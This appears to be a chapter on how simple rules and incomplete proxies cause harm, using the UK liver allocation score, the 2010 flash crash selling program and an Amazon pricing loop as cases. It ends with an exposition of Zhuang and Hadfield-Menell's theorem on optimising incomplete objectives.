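The score decides only some transplants. Emergency patients come first, in order of waiting time, according to *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2026). The score applies only to livers from donors whose brains have died, while livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to individual centres. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025), about 2,400 of the roughly 6,600 transplants in the first seven and a half years came from offers to named patients on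 the main list, which the score ranks.

### Two predictions and a subtraction

The formula uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) describes it as utility minus need, where utility is the patient's predicted survival after a transplant and need is predicted survival without one.

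Each prediction starts from a standard survival curve, which gives the chance that a patient is still alive at each point in time. The coefficients raise or lower this curve to suit the individual. If *S*₁(*t*) is the chance of being alive *t* years after a transplant and *S*₀(*t*) is the chance without one, then

score = ∫₀⁵ *S*₁(*t*) d*t* − ∫₀⁵ *S*₀(*t*) d*t*.

Each integral is the area under a curve, which equals the average time the patient would spend alive over the next five years. The calculation ignores anything that happens after that. The developers chose five years because they had the data for it and lacked longer follow-up, according to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

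Because of the cap, the first integral can vary only a little between patients. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025* gives survival after a planned first transplant in adults as 95% at one year and 83% at five. If deaths are spread evenly between those points, the average recipient lives for about 4.5 of the first five years. The integral cannot exceed five years, so a patient with an excellent outlook can be at most about half a year above the average. Patients can differ much more in how long they would survive without a transplant, so that mostly determines their rank.

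### A patient of 25 and a patient of 60

Amy, who is 25, and George, who is 60, are invented patients. To keep the sums simple, we assume we know exactly how long each would live.

| | Amy, 25 | George, 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 2.5 | 1 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 40 | 15 |
| Gain, counting every year | 37.5 | 14 |
| Gain, counting only the first five years | 2.5 | 4 |

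Amy would gain more than twice as many years as George, but the capped score ranks George higher. It counts only five years after a transplant for each of them, and subtracts more from Amy's total because she would survive longer without one. If a better operation gave Amy 60 years instead of 40, her score would still be 2.5. She would rank above George only if she became so ill that she had less than a year to live without a transplant.

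A somewhat longer cap wouldn't help Amy. With a ten-year cap, George scores 9 and she scores 7.5. He stays 1.5 ahead until the cap passes 15 years, when his gain stops growing, and she draws level at 16.5 years. Real patients don't all die on a predictable date, and more of the older ones will die between their fifth and tenth years, so a ten-year cap would probably help younger patients a little. But the example suggests that the service would need much longer records to fix the ranking just by extending the cap.

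### What researchers and reporters found

*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) tested the score on people who had attended the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to join the UK waiting list. The researchers combined these records with synthetic data to calculate the score's predictions for different age groups.

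| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, capped at five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

UKELD is an older, simpler formula that measures the severity of liver disease from blood tests. The two groups were equally ill by that measure, yet the older group's median score was nearly twice as high. Almost all of the gap comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which differs by 598 days between the groups, while predicted survival with a transplant differs by only 26 days.

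Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer even with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which counts as highly urgent. The researchers also examined the American and Eurotransplant schemes, which didn't prioritise patients by age.

This was a modelling study based on one unit, so it shows how the formula ranks people but not how long they waited. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* (2023) reports that patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer on average than patients over 60 before 2018, and 156 days longer under the new scheme. The headline is misleading, because the gap roughly quadrupled, not the wait. Younger patients were already waiting longer before the score existed, so the score can't account for the whole gap, but the increase is what one would expect from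 the formula.

The problem reached a wide audience in November 2023 through a *Financial Times* investigation, which Narayanan and colleagues summarise. It followed Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who learned by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it and couldn't override it, and she had no way to appeal. When she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand.

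Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could never score high enough to get priority, "no matter how ill". The Edinburgh figures support the weaker claim that many younger patients had to be far more ill than older ones to have the same chance.

### A formula that treated cancer as good for survival

Liver cancer exposed a different fault. For the first three years of the scheme, leaving aside its suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. They were also 58% more likely than patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the waiting list because they had died or become too ill. (The 95% confidence interval runs from 22% to 106%.)

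Attia, Rowe and colleagues found the reason by simulation. They gave simulated patients without cancer the disease and changed nothing else. The patients' chances of an offer fell, because the formula now predicted that they would live longer without a transplant. The median effect was a factor of about 2.1 for a small tumour and 1.5 for a large one.

This mistake came from using separate sets of models for patients with and without cancer, each fitted to different people. Suppose the formula for patients without cancer starts at 20 months and subtracts two for each point on a blood test, and the cancer formula starts at 30 months and subtracts three. Both correctly lower the prediction when the test result is worse. But a patient with a result of 4 gets a prediction of 12 months if they don't have cancer and 18 months if they do. Someone could check every number in each formula and still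 miss the problem unless they put the same patient through both.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the people in the cancer data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) defended the scheme in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. According to a reader's summary beneath Narayanan and colleagues' essay, they argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could be a good reason to make some patients with cancer wait, but it doesn't justify a formula that predicts longer survival for an otherwise identical patient because they have cancer.

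Better modelling could improve the cancer prediction, which was probably wrong even over five years. The five-year predictions for younger patients may be accurate, but the score would still miss most of what a transplant could do for them because it doesn't count survival beyond five years. The low ranking of younger patients is therefore the clearer example of a proxy leaving out part of the true goal, as cost did in the health-risk score.

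### Fewer deaths on the waiting list

The transplant service told BBC News that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives. Its detailed case is in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024). Before the launch, the service's statisticians had simulated ranking patients by survival without a transplant, by survival after one, and by the difference between the two. They compared how many patients would die on the waiting list and how many years of life patients would have under each method, and chose to rank patients by the difference.

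After two years of the scheme, deaths on the waiting list had fallen significantly, patients lived longer after joining the list, and survival after transplants hadn't got worse. Allen and colleagues concluded that the scheme had met its objectives.

A good argument for this approach is that if George is likely to die within a year and Amy isn't, offering him the first liver may save both of them, provided another arrives in time for her. Attia, Webb and colleagues acknowledge that death rates on the waiting list became equal across age groups after the scheme began. Giving younger patients more priority could mean more people in their sixties die waiting.

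The comparison before and after 2018 can't show that the score saved lives, because the service moved from regional to national offering at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the improvement came from this move, a better estimate of who was in most danger, or both. Later figures are also less impressive. In the three years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. In the years since, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, so the later figures don't show that the scheme stopped working, but they make its early success harder to interpret.

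A count of deaths also leaves out what happens to people who survive a long wait. PSC Support's *NLOS Review: Joint Patient Response* (2025), which seven patient organisations signed, quotes a patient who waited more than three years and became too ill to work. The patient received a liver at 39 and had to restart their career. The organisations asked the service to include quality of life in its decisions, although they accepted that it is hard to compare between diseases.

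### Who read it and who checked it by age

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the cap of five years "diminishes the benefits for younger patients", according to official feedback quoted by Narayanan and colleagues. The group also objected that young adults would have to compete directly with everyone else, and that the model didn't count the damage a long wait could do to a career or the chance of having a family.

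The group needed only a description of the objective to see this. It isn't clear why the developers went ahead, but they may have underestimated the size of the effect. Even their 2024 paper, which discusses the cap as a limitation, doesn't mention that it lowers young patients' priority, as Narayanan and colleagues point out.

The service held roadshows to explain the scheme to surgeons, nurses and transplant coordinators, and PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme Introduced* told patients to expect a letter about the new score. But the service's public communications emphasised the list of inputs, from which readers could learn little about the cap. A doctor who saw age on the list could reasonably have assumed that the score favoured the young, because they have more years to gain.

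Most patients couldn't have worked out their own scores from the coefficients. Meredith discovered how strongly age counted by using an online calculator built by surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team. She could enter her details, change her age and see how the result changed. This was more useful than reading the formula and required no statistics. In April 2025, the patient organisations were still complaining that the weights were unclear and asking for an independent review of the calculation.

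Because the formula was published, outsiders could check it. Harrison's team could build the calculator, and he and his fellow researchers could run thousands of patients through the formula without needing access to the service's computers. But nobody was required to check the scores by age before the launch and publish the results, and the people who later found a problem had no power to change the score.

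The service could fix ordinary bugs quickly. On 11 September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally changed which patients appeared on the liver list, and the service removed the change eight days later. In that case, everyone could agree on what the program should have done. Correcting the preference for older patients, however, meant deciding whose lives should count for more, and the service still hadn't finished the correction more than ten years after the first warning.

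### Changes up to 2026

The service updated the score's estimates on 4 October 2022 to address the problem with cancer. On 23 May 2023, it set the coefficient for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer. Neither change removed the five-year cap. In 2025, the patient organisations were still asking whether the cancer revision had worked.

An official review of the whole scheme produced draft recommendations in September 2025. The charity PSC Support, which represents people with a bile duct disease often diagnosed in young adults, describes them in *NLOS: Our Response to the Review* (2025). The draft advised against using age as an unadjusted variable and linked these patients' long waits to how the score weighs age. It also recommended an appeals process, a calculator for patients and doctors, and a simpler score based on need, with measures such as quality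 of life.

A score based only on need would rank Amy and George equally if they were equally ill. That would end the preference for older patients but give Amy no credit for the extra decades she stands to gain. Removing the cap would give her full credit, but George would score at most 15 even if he had only days to live, far below Amy's 37.5, and people his age might almost never reach the top of the list. As a compromise, Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the service keep a benefit score but adjust it so that the ages of those who receive livers match what society considers fair, which someone would still have to decide.

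The charity PSC Support complained that the service had failed for more than five years to make adjustments it had already agreed to, and called for computer systems that could handle such changes. Until a new scheme is shown to work, the charity wants centres to keep choosing who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, because doctors have used these livers to help patients whom the score ranks low.

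Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe appears to be the Leeds researcher who co-wrote both the cancer study and the age study.

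## The selling program in the flash crash of May 2010

The selling program in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 set its pace by a single measurement, the number of contracts traded in the previous minute. That afternoon, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value.

The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint study by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate futures and shares in the United States. The study doesn't name the seller, but FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund company.

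### A rule that ignored price and time

The fund decided to sell 75,000 E-mini futures to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. These contracts follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies, so a seller gains when the index falls, and this gain offsets losses on shares. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion in total, or about $55,000 each.

The number of buyers at any moment is limited, so a seller who offers 75,000 contracts at once will get a terrible price. Large sellers therefore use programs that release an order in small pieces. The fund's program aimed to sell at 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The program used volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb, which is usually reasonable because heavy trading tends to mean plenty of buyers.

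Barclays supplied the widely used program and Waddell & Reed chose the settings, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The rule had no learned parameters and was short enough for anyone at the fund to write down.

The fund had made one of the only two other single-day sales of that size in the previous twelve months. It handled that sale more carefully, combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May, the whole sale took about 20 minutes. Officials speculated that the fund chose the faster method because it was already late in the trading day, but they gave no other explanation.

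### From 2:32 to 2:51

Investors were already worried about government debt in Europe when the program began selling at 2:32 p.m. in New York. Offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30.

The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to buy and sell very quickly and try not to hold much at any time. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. During those four minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of all trading, and the price fell by about 3%.

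The rise in volume made the program sell faster, but much of that volume came from fast traders passing the same contracts back and forth, which the CFTC and SEC call a "hot-potato" effect. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the fast traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped another 1.7%, and offers to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. Volume was now a poor measure of how much selling the market could absorb, since it was far higher than at 2:32 even though hardly any buyers were left.

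Between 2:32 and 2:45, traders who were reducing their holdings for longer than a few moments sold more than 80,000 contracts, including the program's 35,000. Traders who wanted to add to their holdings bought only about 50,000.

At 2:45:28, the exchange's computers stopped all trading in E-minis for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that this safeguard exists because of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The exchange paused E-mini trading if a cascade of these orders would have moved the price more than six index points. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. An auction then set a new starting price. Some of the selling pressure eased during the pause, more buyers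 appeared, and prices soon began to recover.

The program kept selling until about 2:51. It sold its last 40,000 contracts at roughly 7,000 a minute, compared with an average of 2,700 a minute before the pause, yet prices rose rapidly. Fast selling alone was therefore not enough to cause a crash; the availability of buyers also mattered.

A second crisis, in individual shares, began at about 2:45. Many firms that usually stood ready to buy shares had programs that paused automatically when prices moved too far. Each pause protected the firm, but together the pauses removed these buyers from the market. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 levels, some at a penny or less and others as high as $100,000.

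These absurd prices came from another rule that was followed only to the letter. Market makers, firms that had agreed to quote prices for a share continuously, had to offer both to buy and to sell it. A firm that wanted to withdraw could comply by offering to buy at a penny. This was specification gaming, since the offer met the requirement without giving sellers a price they could use. The penny offers did no harm until every better offer disappeared and automatic orders from ordinary investors reached them. The exchanges later cancelled all trades at least 60% away from the earlier price, so someone who had sold at half price apparently still bore the loss.

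### How volume can feed on itself

*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), an economist's blog post, summarizes the official account as a loop in which selling raised volume and higher volume led to more selling. A small model shows when such a loop stabilizes and when it keeps growing.

Let *B* be the number of contracts that would trade each minute without the program, and let *V* be the number that traded in the last minute. The program now sells 0.09*V*. Suppose each contract it sells creates *k* contracts of volume, counting the sale itself and every time another trader passes the contract on. The next minute's volume is then

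*B* + 0.09*kV*.

Volume stops changing when this equals *V*, which happens at

*V* = *B*/(1 − 0.09*k*).

If each contract sold creates five contracts of volume, trading settles at 1.82*B*. The formula only works if 0.09*k* is less than 1, which means *k* must be below about 11.1. Above that, each minute's selling creates enough volume to make the program sell faster in the next minute, and volume grows without limit. The table shows what happens if *B* is 10,000 contracts and the program starts after a minute of ordinary trading.

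| Volume created by each sale (*k*) | Volume after 1 minute | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,900 | 10,989 | 10,989 | 10,989 |
| 5 | 14,500 | 18,031 | 18,179 | 18,182 |
| 10 | 19,000 | 46,856 | 68,619 | 100,000 |
| 12 | 20,800 | 73,359 | 166,455 | No limit |

A fund that tried the program on a day when *k* was 5 would see volume rise and level off, and might reasonably conclude that the rule was safe. But the same program can become unstable if other traders trade contracts among themselves more often, as they might when few people want to hold them.

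With a target of 3% of volume instead of 9%, the loop is stable for any *k* below 33. If *k* is 12, volume settles at about 1.56*B*, and the program needs about two hours and 40 minutes to sell 75,000 contracts. The target share is the optimisation pressure here, and if it is tripled to 9%, volume keeps growing and the program would finish in 11 minutes.

The model leaves out a good deal. The real *k* would change from one second to the next, and a falling price might attract bargain hunters or frighten them away. The program also had only 75,000 contracts to sell, so nothing could have grown for ever. The model shows that a one-line rule can produce runaway selling, but not how much of the crash came about in this way. (A recommender can form a similar loop with its users when it learns from clicks on its own suggestions.)

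### The exchange's reply

The day after the official study came out, CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, defended the seller and said its markets had worked properly. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and that the program sold more than half of them while prices were rising. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the program accounted for less than 5% of sales. CME Group had an interest in defending its market and a customer, but one can accept its figures and still question its conclusion.

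The 5% figure is compatible with the loop. The program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's volume, so if volume doubled from one minute to the next, its share of the new total would be only 4.5%. The hot-potato trading also inflated the total. A better comparison is with the 80,000 contracts sold by traders who were really reducing their holdings. The program sold 35,000 of those, or about 44%.

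CME Group also argued that the orders adapted to the market's liquidity (roughly, how easily people can trade without moving the price) because they followed its volume. But volume did not track liquidity during the crash, and the CFTC and SEC concluded that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity, especially when prices are moving sharply.

### Fast traders and a man near Heathrow

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether high-frequency traders had caused the crash, as many people suspected. They used records from more than 15,000 trading accounts, covering the day of the crash and the three days before it. They classed the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings as high-frequency traders. As a group, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 the program was selling. Their purchases and sales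 followed price changes in the same way during the crash as before it, but the slower market makers' pattern changed.

Kyle argues in his slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, that the fast traders held positions too small to cause the crash or to prevent it. He adds that their hot-potato trading sped up the 9% program and probably worsened its effect on prices. On this view, the fast programs were behaving normally, but that behaviour was dangerous in combination with the seller's rule.

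This agrees with the official account but isn't independent support for it. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the official study had drawn on an early version of their paper.

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, put more weight on a breakdown in arbitrage between the futures and share markets. When futures are cheaper than the matching shares, arbitrageurs normally buy the futures and sell the shares, which lets a seller of futures benefit from buyers in the share market. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller has to rely on whoever is trading futures at that moment. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. They find that such a breakdown can be extremely costly for a large seller, so the program may have harmed its owner as well as everyone else.

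Researchers disagreed about what kind of orders the program sent. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Nanex, a market data company, believed the program never sent orders that would trade immediately, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were of a type that trades immediately at the best available price. The difference matters because a seller who waits for buyers usually pushes the price down less than one who sells immediately.

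In April 2015, five years after the crash, police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his house near Heathrow Airport. The American authorities accused him of *spoofing*, which means placing large orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before anyone can accept. They alleged that he had made $40 million (Peterson, 2015, *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"*). In its complaint, the CFTC claimed that his activity "directly contributed" to the crash (quoted in Nautilus, *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*).

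The economist Eric Aldrich, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and Joseph Grundfest, a former SEC commissioner, studied that day's trading at the level of milliseconds, Fortune (2016) reports. *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010* summarises their conclusion that Sarao's orders, even if illegal, were "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash. Like the official study, they blamed the state of the market together with a large, badly executed sale. Sarao's 2016 guilty plea to spoofing and wire fraud establishes that he deceived other traders, but not that he caused the crash.

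Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit", and this still seems right. The sale probably did a great deal of harm because it came so quickly in a market already short of buyers. It is less certain how much the volume loop added, since nobody can rerun the afternoon with a different rule. The fund's earlier sale, spread over more than five hours, is the nearest comparison, but market conditions may have been different that day.

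### A book priced at $23 million

A second loop is much easier to reconstruct. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, April 2011) describes how a researcher in Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were basing their prices on each other's. The Register (2011) quotes Eisen's finding that profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's once a day. Several hours later, bordeebook's price would change to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, cites a report that Amazon sellers could set such rules themselves using other companies' software.

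Each rule makes sense on its own. If a rival charges a steady $50, profnath's rule gives $49.92, just low enough to be the cheapest, and bordeebook's gives $63.53. In a passage that Lu copied to a trading forum, Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and charged more because it would have to buy profnath's copy to fill an order. He thought it relied on its better customer ratings to attract buyers.

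Together, the rules multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

in each round, a rise of about 27% a day. A new copy that started at $50 would pass $23 million after 55 rounds, or about eight weeks. The figures fit the real prices closely. If profnath was charging $1,730,045.91, then bordeebook's matching price was about $2.2 million, and ten more rounds take that to within $100 of the actual peak of $23,698,655.93. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), the price reached that peak on 18 April, when profnath noticed and lowered it.

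This loop and the volume model have the same mathematics. In both, the quantity grows without limit if each round multiplies it by more than 1. The multiplier is 0.9983 × 1.270589 for the books and 0.09*k* for the selling program. If both booksellers had used profnath's rule, the multiplier would have been about 0.997 and the price would have fallen, halving roughly every 204 rounds. Neither seller could tell from its own rule alone whether the price would rise or fall.

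Both booksellers used a rival's price as a proxy for what a buyer would pay. Their pricing rules did not factor in the used copies at $35.54, just as the selling program did not factor in the falling price of the contracts it was selling. Presumably nobody paid $23 million for the book, so the harm was slight, perhaps a few lost sales and some embarrassment.

### What each owner knew

The owners of these rules could know them completely, but the harm came from how the rules interacted. The market as a whole was arguably still opaque. Fast traders didn't publish their programs, and CME Group says that other traders didn't know how much the fund was selling. The regulators needed nearly five months to publish their full reconstruction, even with access to records that no trader had.

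This objection is partly right, but the owners could have prevented the worst results without knowing each other's rules. Bordeebook could have set a maximum price of $200. The fund had taken price into account in its earlier sale, and it could have set its program to slow down or stop when the price fell too far. These limits would have worked whatever the other programs did.

The selling program also differs from the boat and the social media feeds because it was not designed to increase volume. It used volume as a measurement, and its own sales helped make that measurement wrong. It is therefore a clearer example of harm caused by a known rule than of specification gaming in the strict sense.

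The flash crash was an emergency, rather than a joke like the booksellers' loop, because it happened much faster. The booksellers' loop repeated once a day, so a person could notice it and fix it. If it had repeated every minute, the price of a $50 book would have passed $23 million in under an hour. In the futures market, the steepest part of the fall lasted four and a half minutes, which was too short for most people to work out what was happening. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned of this danger in 1960.

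The pause in E-mini trading worked because the price triggered it, whichever programs were moving the price, so nobody had to understand the fall first. It also applied to everyone at once. In the share market, firms had paused separately, which left the remaining orders with no one to trade with at a sensible price. After their preliminary report in May, the regulators announced similar automatic halts, known as circuit breakers, for every share in the S&P 500.

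## Why optimising an incomplete objective ends in loss

The selling program took no account of price, and the health-risk score took no account of illness that never produced a bill. In both cases, the harm fell on what the rule left out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) that, under fairly general conditions, a system that keeps optimising an incomplete objective will eventually leave people worse off than before it started.

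### The model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the state of the world as a list of *L* numbers, *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s_L*). Each number, called an attribute, measures something people value. The *utility* of a state, *U*(*s*), measures how good it is for people overall. Utility rises if any attribute rises and the others stay the same.

The attributes can't all rise for ever, because time, money and attention are limited. The model represents this with a constraint, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with every attribute. At the limit, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute *i* also has a minimum value, *bᵢ*.

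The designer gives a robot (the paper's word for any AI system) a proxy that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes and increases with each of these. The robot then changes the world gradually, always staying within the constraint, and moves the proxy towards the highest value the constraint allows.

This proxy's only fault is that it is incomplete, which makes it better than many real ones. It measures the attributes it includes without error, and all of them are worth having, whereas Facebook's points also counted insults.

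### A feed with four attributes

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue (*r*), the quality of engagement (*e*), the diversity of content (*d*) and the well-being of the community (*w*). Utility is their sum, *r* + *e* + *d* + *w*, and the limit on users' attention and screen space is

*r*² + *e*² + *d*² + *w*² ≤ 100.

Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

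The paper gives no starting values, but its hypothetical feed is chronological or random, with plenty of diversity and well-being. Suppose the feed starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), no attribute can fall below zero, and the system raises revenue and engagement equally.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
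| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the system does people a lot of good. Revenue is scarce and diversity is plentiful, so giving up a little diversity allows about seven times as much additional revenue. By the time revenue reaches 7, a little more revenue requires giving up about seven times as much diversity. The last step raises the proxy by 1% and eliminates the remaining diversity and well-being.

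The proxy rises all the way down the table, so its values alone don't show where utility peaks. When it reaches 14, seven times its starting value, users are exactly as well off as they were at the start. Evaluators who ended a trial at the second row would have found users better off and recommended optimising further.

### How far the missing attributes fall

Theorem 1 covers the case in which the state converges to some point *s*\*. Every attribute *k* that the proxy doesn't mention then ends up at its lower bound *bₖ*, so *s*\**ₖ* = *bₖ*.

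To prove this, suppose that the robot has stopped while diversity is still above its floor. Lowering diversity slightly would leave some room under the constraint, which the robot could use to raise revenue. This would raise the proxy, so the robot can't have reached the maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this needn't be bad, since people may be able to live with the floor. Theorem 2 deals with how bad it can get. For any level of utility *u*, they call a problem *u-costly* if pushing the proxy to its limit must bring utility down to *u* or lower. The theorem states that the set

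{*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*}

is compact for every *u* if and only if the following holds: for every *u*, every incomplete proxy of the kind described and every unmentioned attribute *k*, there is a number *B* such that optimisation is *u*-costly whenever *bₖ* is below *B*.

A set is compact if it includes its own edges and doesn't extend to infinity. The set here includes its edges because *U* and *C* are continuous, so the condition requires only that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*.

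To see the difference this makes, suppose a bank customer has two accounts, both starting at zero, and cares only about the total. A program has to increase the balance of the current account by drawing on the savings account, which has an overdraft. If transfers are free, the program can move a million pounds and the total is still zero. The set isn't compact, because the balances can move apart without limit and leave the customer no poorer. Now suppose the bank takes a 10% fee on every transfer in either direction, so that moving £1 million costs the customer £100,000. The set is now compact, and the program will ruin the customer if the overdraft is large enough. The overdraft limit corresponds to the floor *bₖ*.

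The proof of the theorem follows the same lines. If the set of states with utility of at least *u* is compact, one of them must have the highest proxy value. If the floor is low enough, the robot can raise the proxy value above that of this best acceptable state by lowering an unmentioned attribute a little further and raising a mentioned one. The new state must have utility below *u*, because its proxy value is higher than that of any acceptable state. A robot that keeps pushing the proxy towards its maximum will eventually exceed the best acceptable state's proxy value, and every state it reaches after that is unacceptable.

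Conversely, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the set isn't compact, some incomplete proxy can rise as far as possible along some route while utility keeps returning to at least *u*. Harm is then possible but not guaranteed.

The proof does not depend on how the robot works. It could use a neural network, a table or a person with a calculator, as long as the proxy keeps rising towards its maximum. The paper treats the robot as a black box, but publishing all of its code would not change the result. The robot also has no goal besides the one it was given. The loss follows from the proxy, the constraint and what people value, so a designer would need to study those to predict it.

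### When the loss doesn't come

The theorem assumes that the missing attributes can fall far enough. In the feed, they can't fall below zero, which limits the damage. If the designers add diversity to the proxy and leave out only well-being, the system ends at about (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0). Utility there is 17.3, which is below the maximum of 20 but above the original 16. An incomplete proxy can therefore bring a lasting improvement if it omits few attributes and those attributes can't fall far.

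The paper presents the feed as a case of Theorem 2, but the example doesn't quite fit. The model requires *C* to rise with every attribute, and a sum of squares doesn't do that below zero. There, lowering diversity further raises *C*, which uses up room instead of freeing it, so the loss in the feed is real but limited.

For a loss to occur, the limit on what is feasible also has to bind. Suppose the feed starts at (1, 1, 3, 3), where the squares add up to only 20. The system can raise revenue and engagement to 6.4 each before it has to reduce diversity or well-being, and utility rises from 8 to 18.8. Even if the system then continues to the end, utility finishes at 14.1, well above where it began. A badly run system may have a lot of this slack. There is none in allocating livers or places on a hospital programme, since each one that goes to one patient is denied to another.

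The theorem also describes what happens in the limit, but real systems stop optimising at some point. A system that stopped at (5, 5, 5, 5) would be ideal. But the theorem gives no way to know when to stop, and designers who could measure utility continuously would have put it in the proxy. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance and so need a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. This may be too pessimistic about ordinary products, because a survey that is much too expensive to run on every post can still show, a few times a year, whether users are getting happier or angrier. Their argument is harder to answer for a system that could do irreversible damage between two surveys.

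Finally, the theorem assumes that nobody changes the proxy. Much of the paper is about what happens if somebody does.

### Leaving things alone

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider a robot that must keep every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value. The designer sets the proxy equal to the true utility with the omitted attributes fixed at those values. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility, so overoptimisation is impossible.

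The rule can be so safe that it is useless. In the feed that starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units. With those two frozen, the squares of revenue and engagement can sum to at most 2, so the system cannot improve on the (1, 1) it already has. People never get the improvement from 16 to 20, because it requires giving up some diversity.

It is also hard to see how a robot could obey the rule. The designers left out well-being because they couldn't measure it, and a robot can't easily hold constant something nobody can measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that the list of things to leave alone is presumably long and partly unknown.

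### Changing the proxy as the world changes

The other remedy is to let people check the state of the world at regular intervals and then replace the proxy, keep it or switch the robot off. Without further assumptions, this achieves nothing, because the robot could instantly destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue. The only plan with a guarantee is therefore to switch it off immediately.

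Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only when this helps to raise the proxy. They also define the *sensitivity* of attribute *i* as

(∂*U*/∂*sᵢ*) / (∂*C*/∂*sᵢ*),

which is how much utility people gain for each unit of the limited resource spent on that attribute. Theorem 3 states that if the proxy consists of the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivities, then any efficient improvement in the proxy also improves utility, as long as the world stays close enough to where it was.

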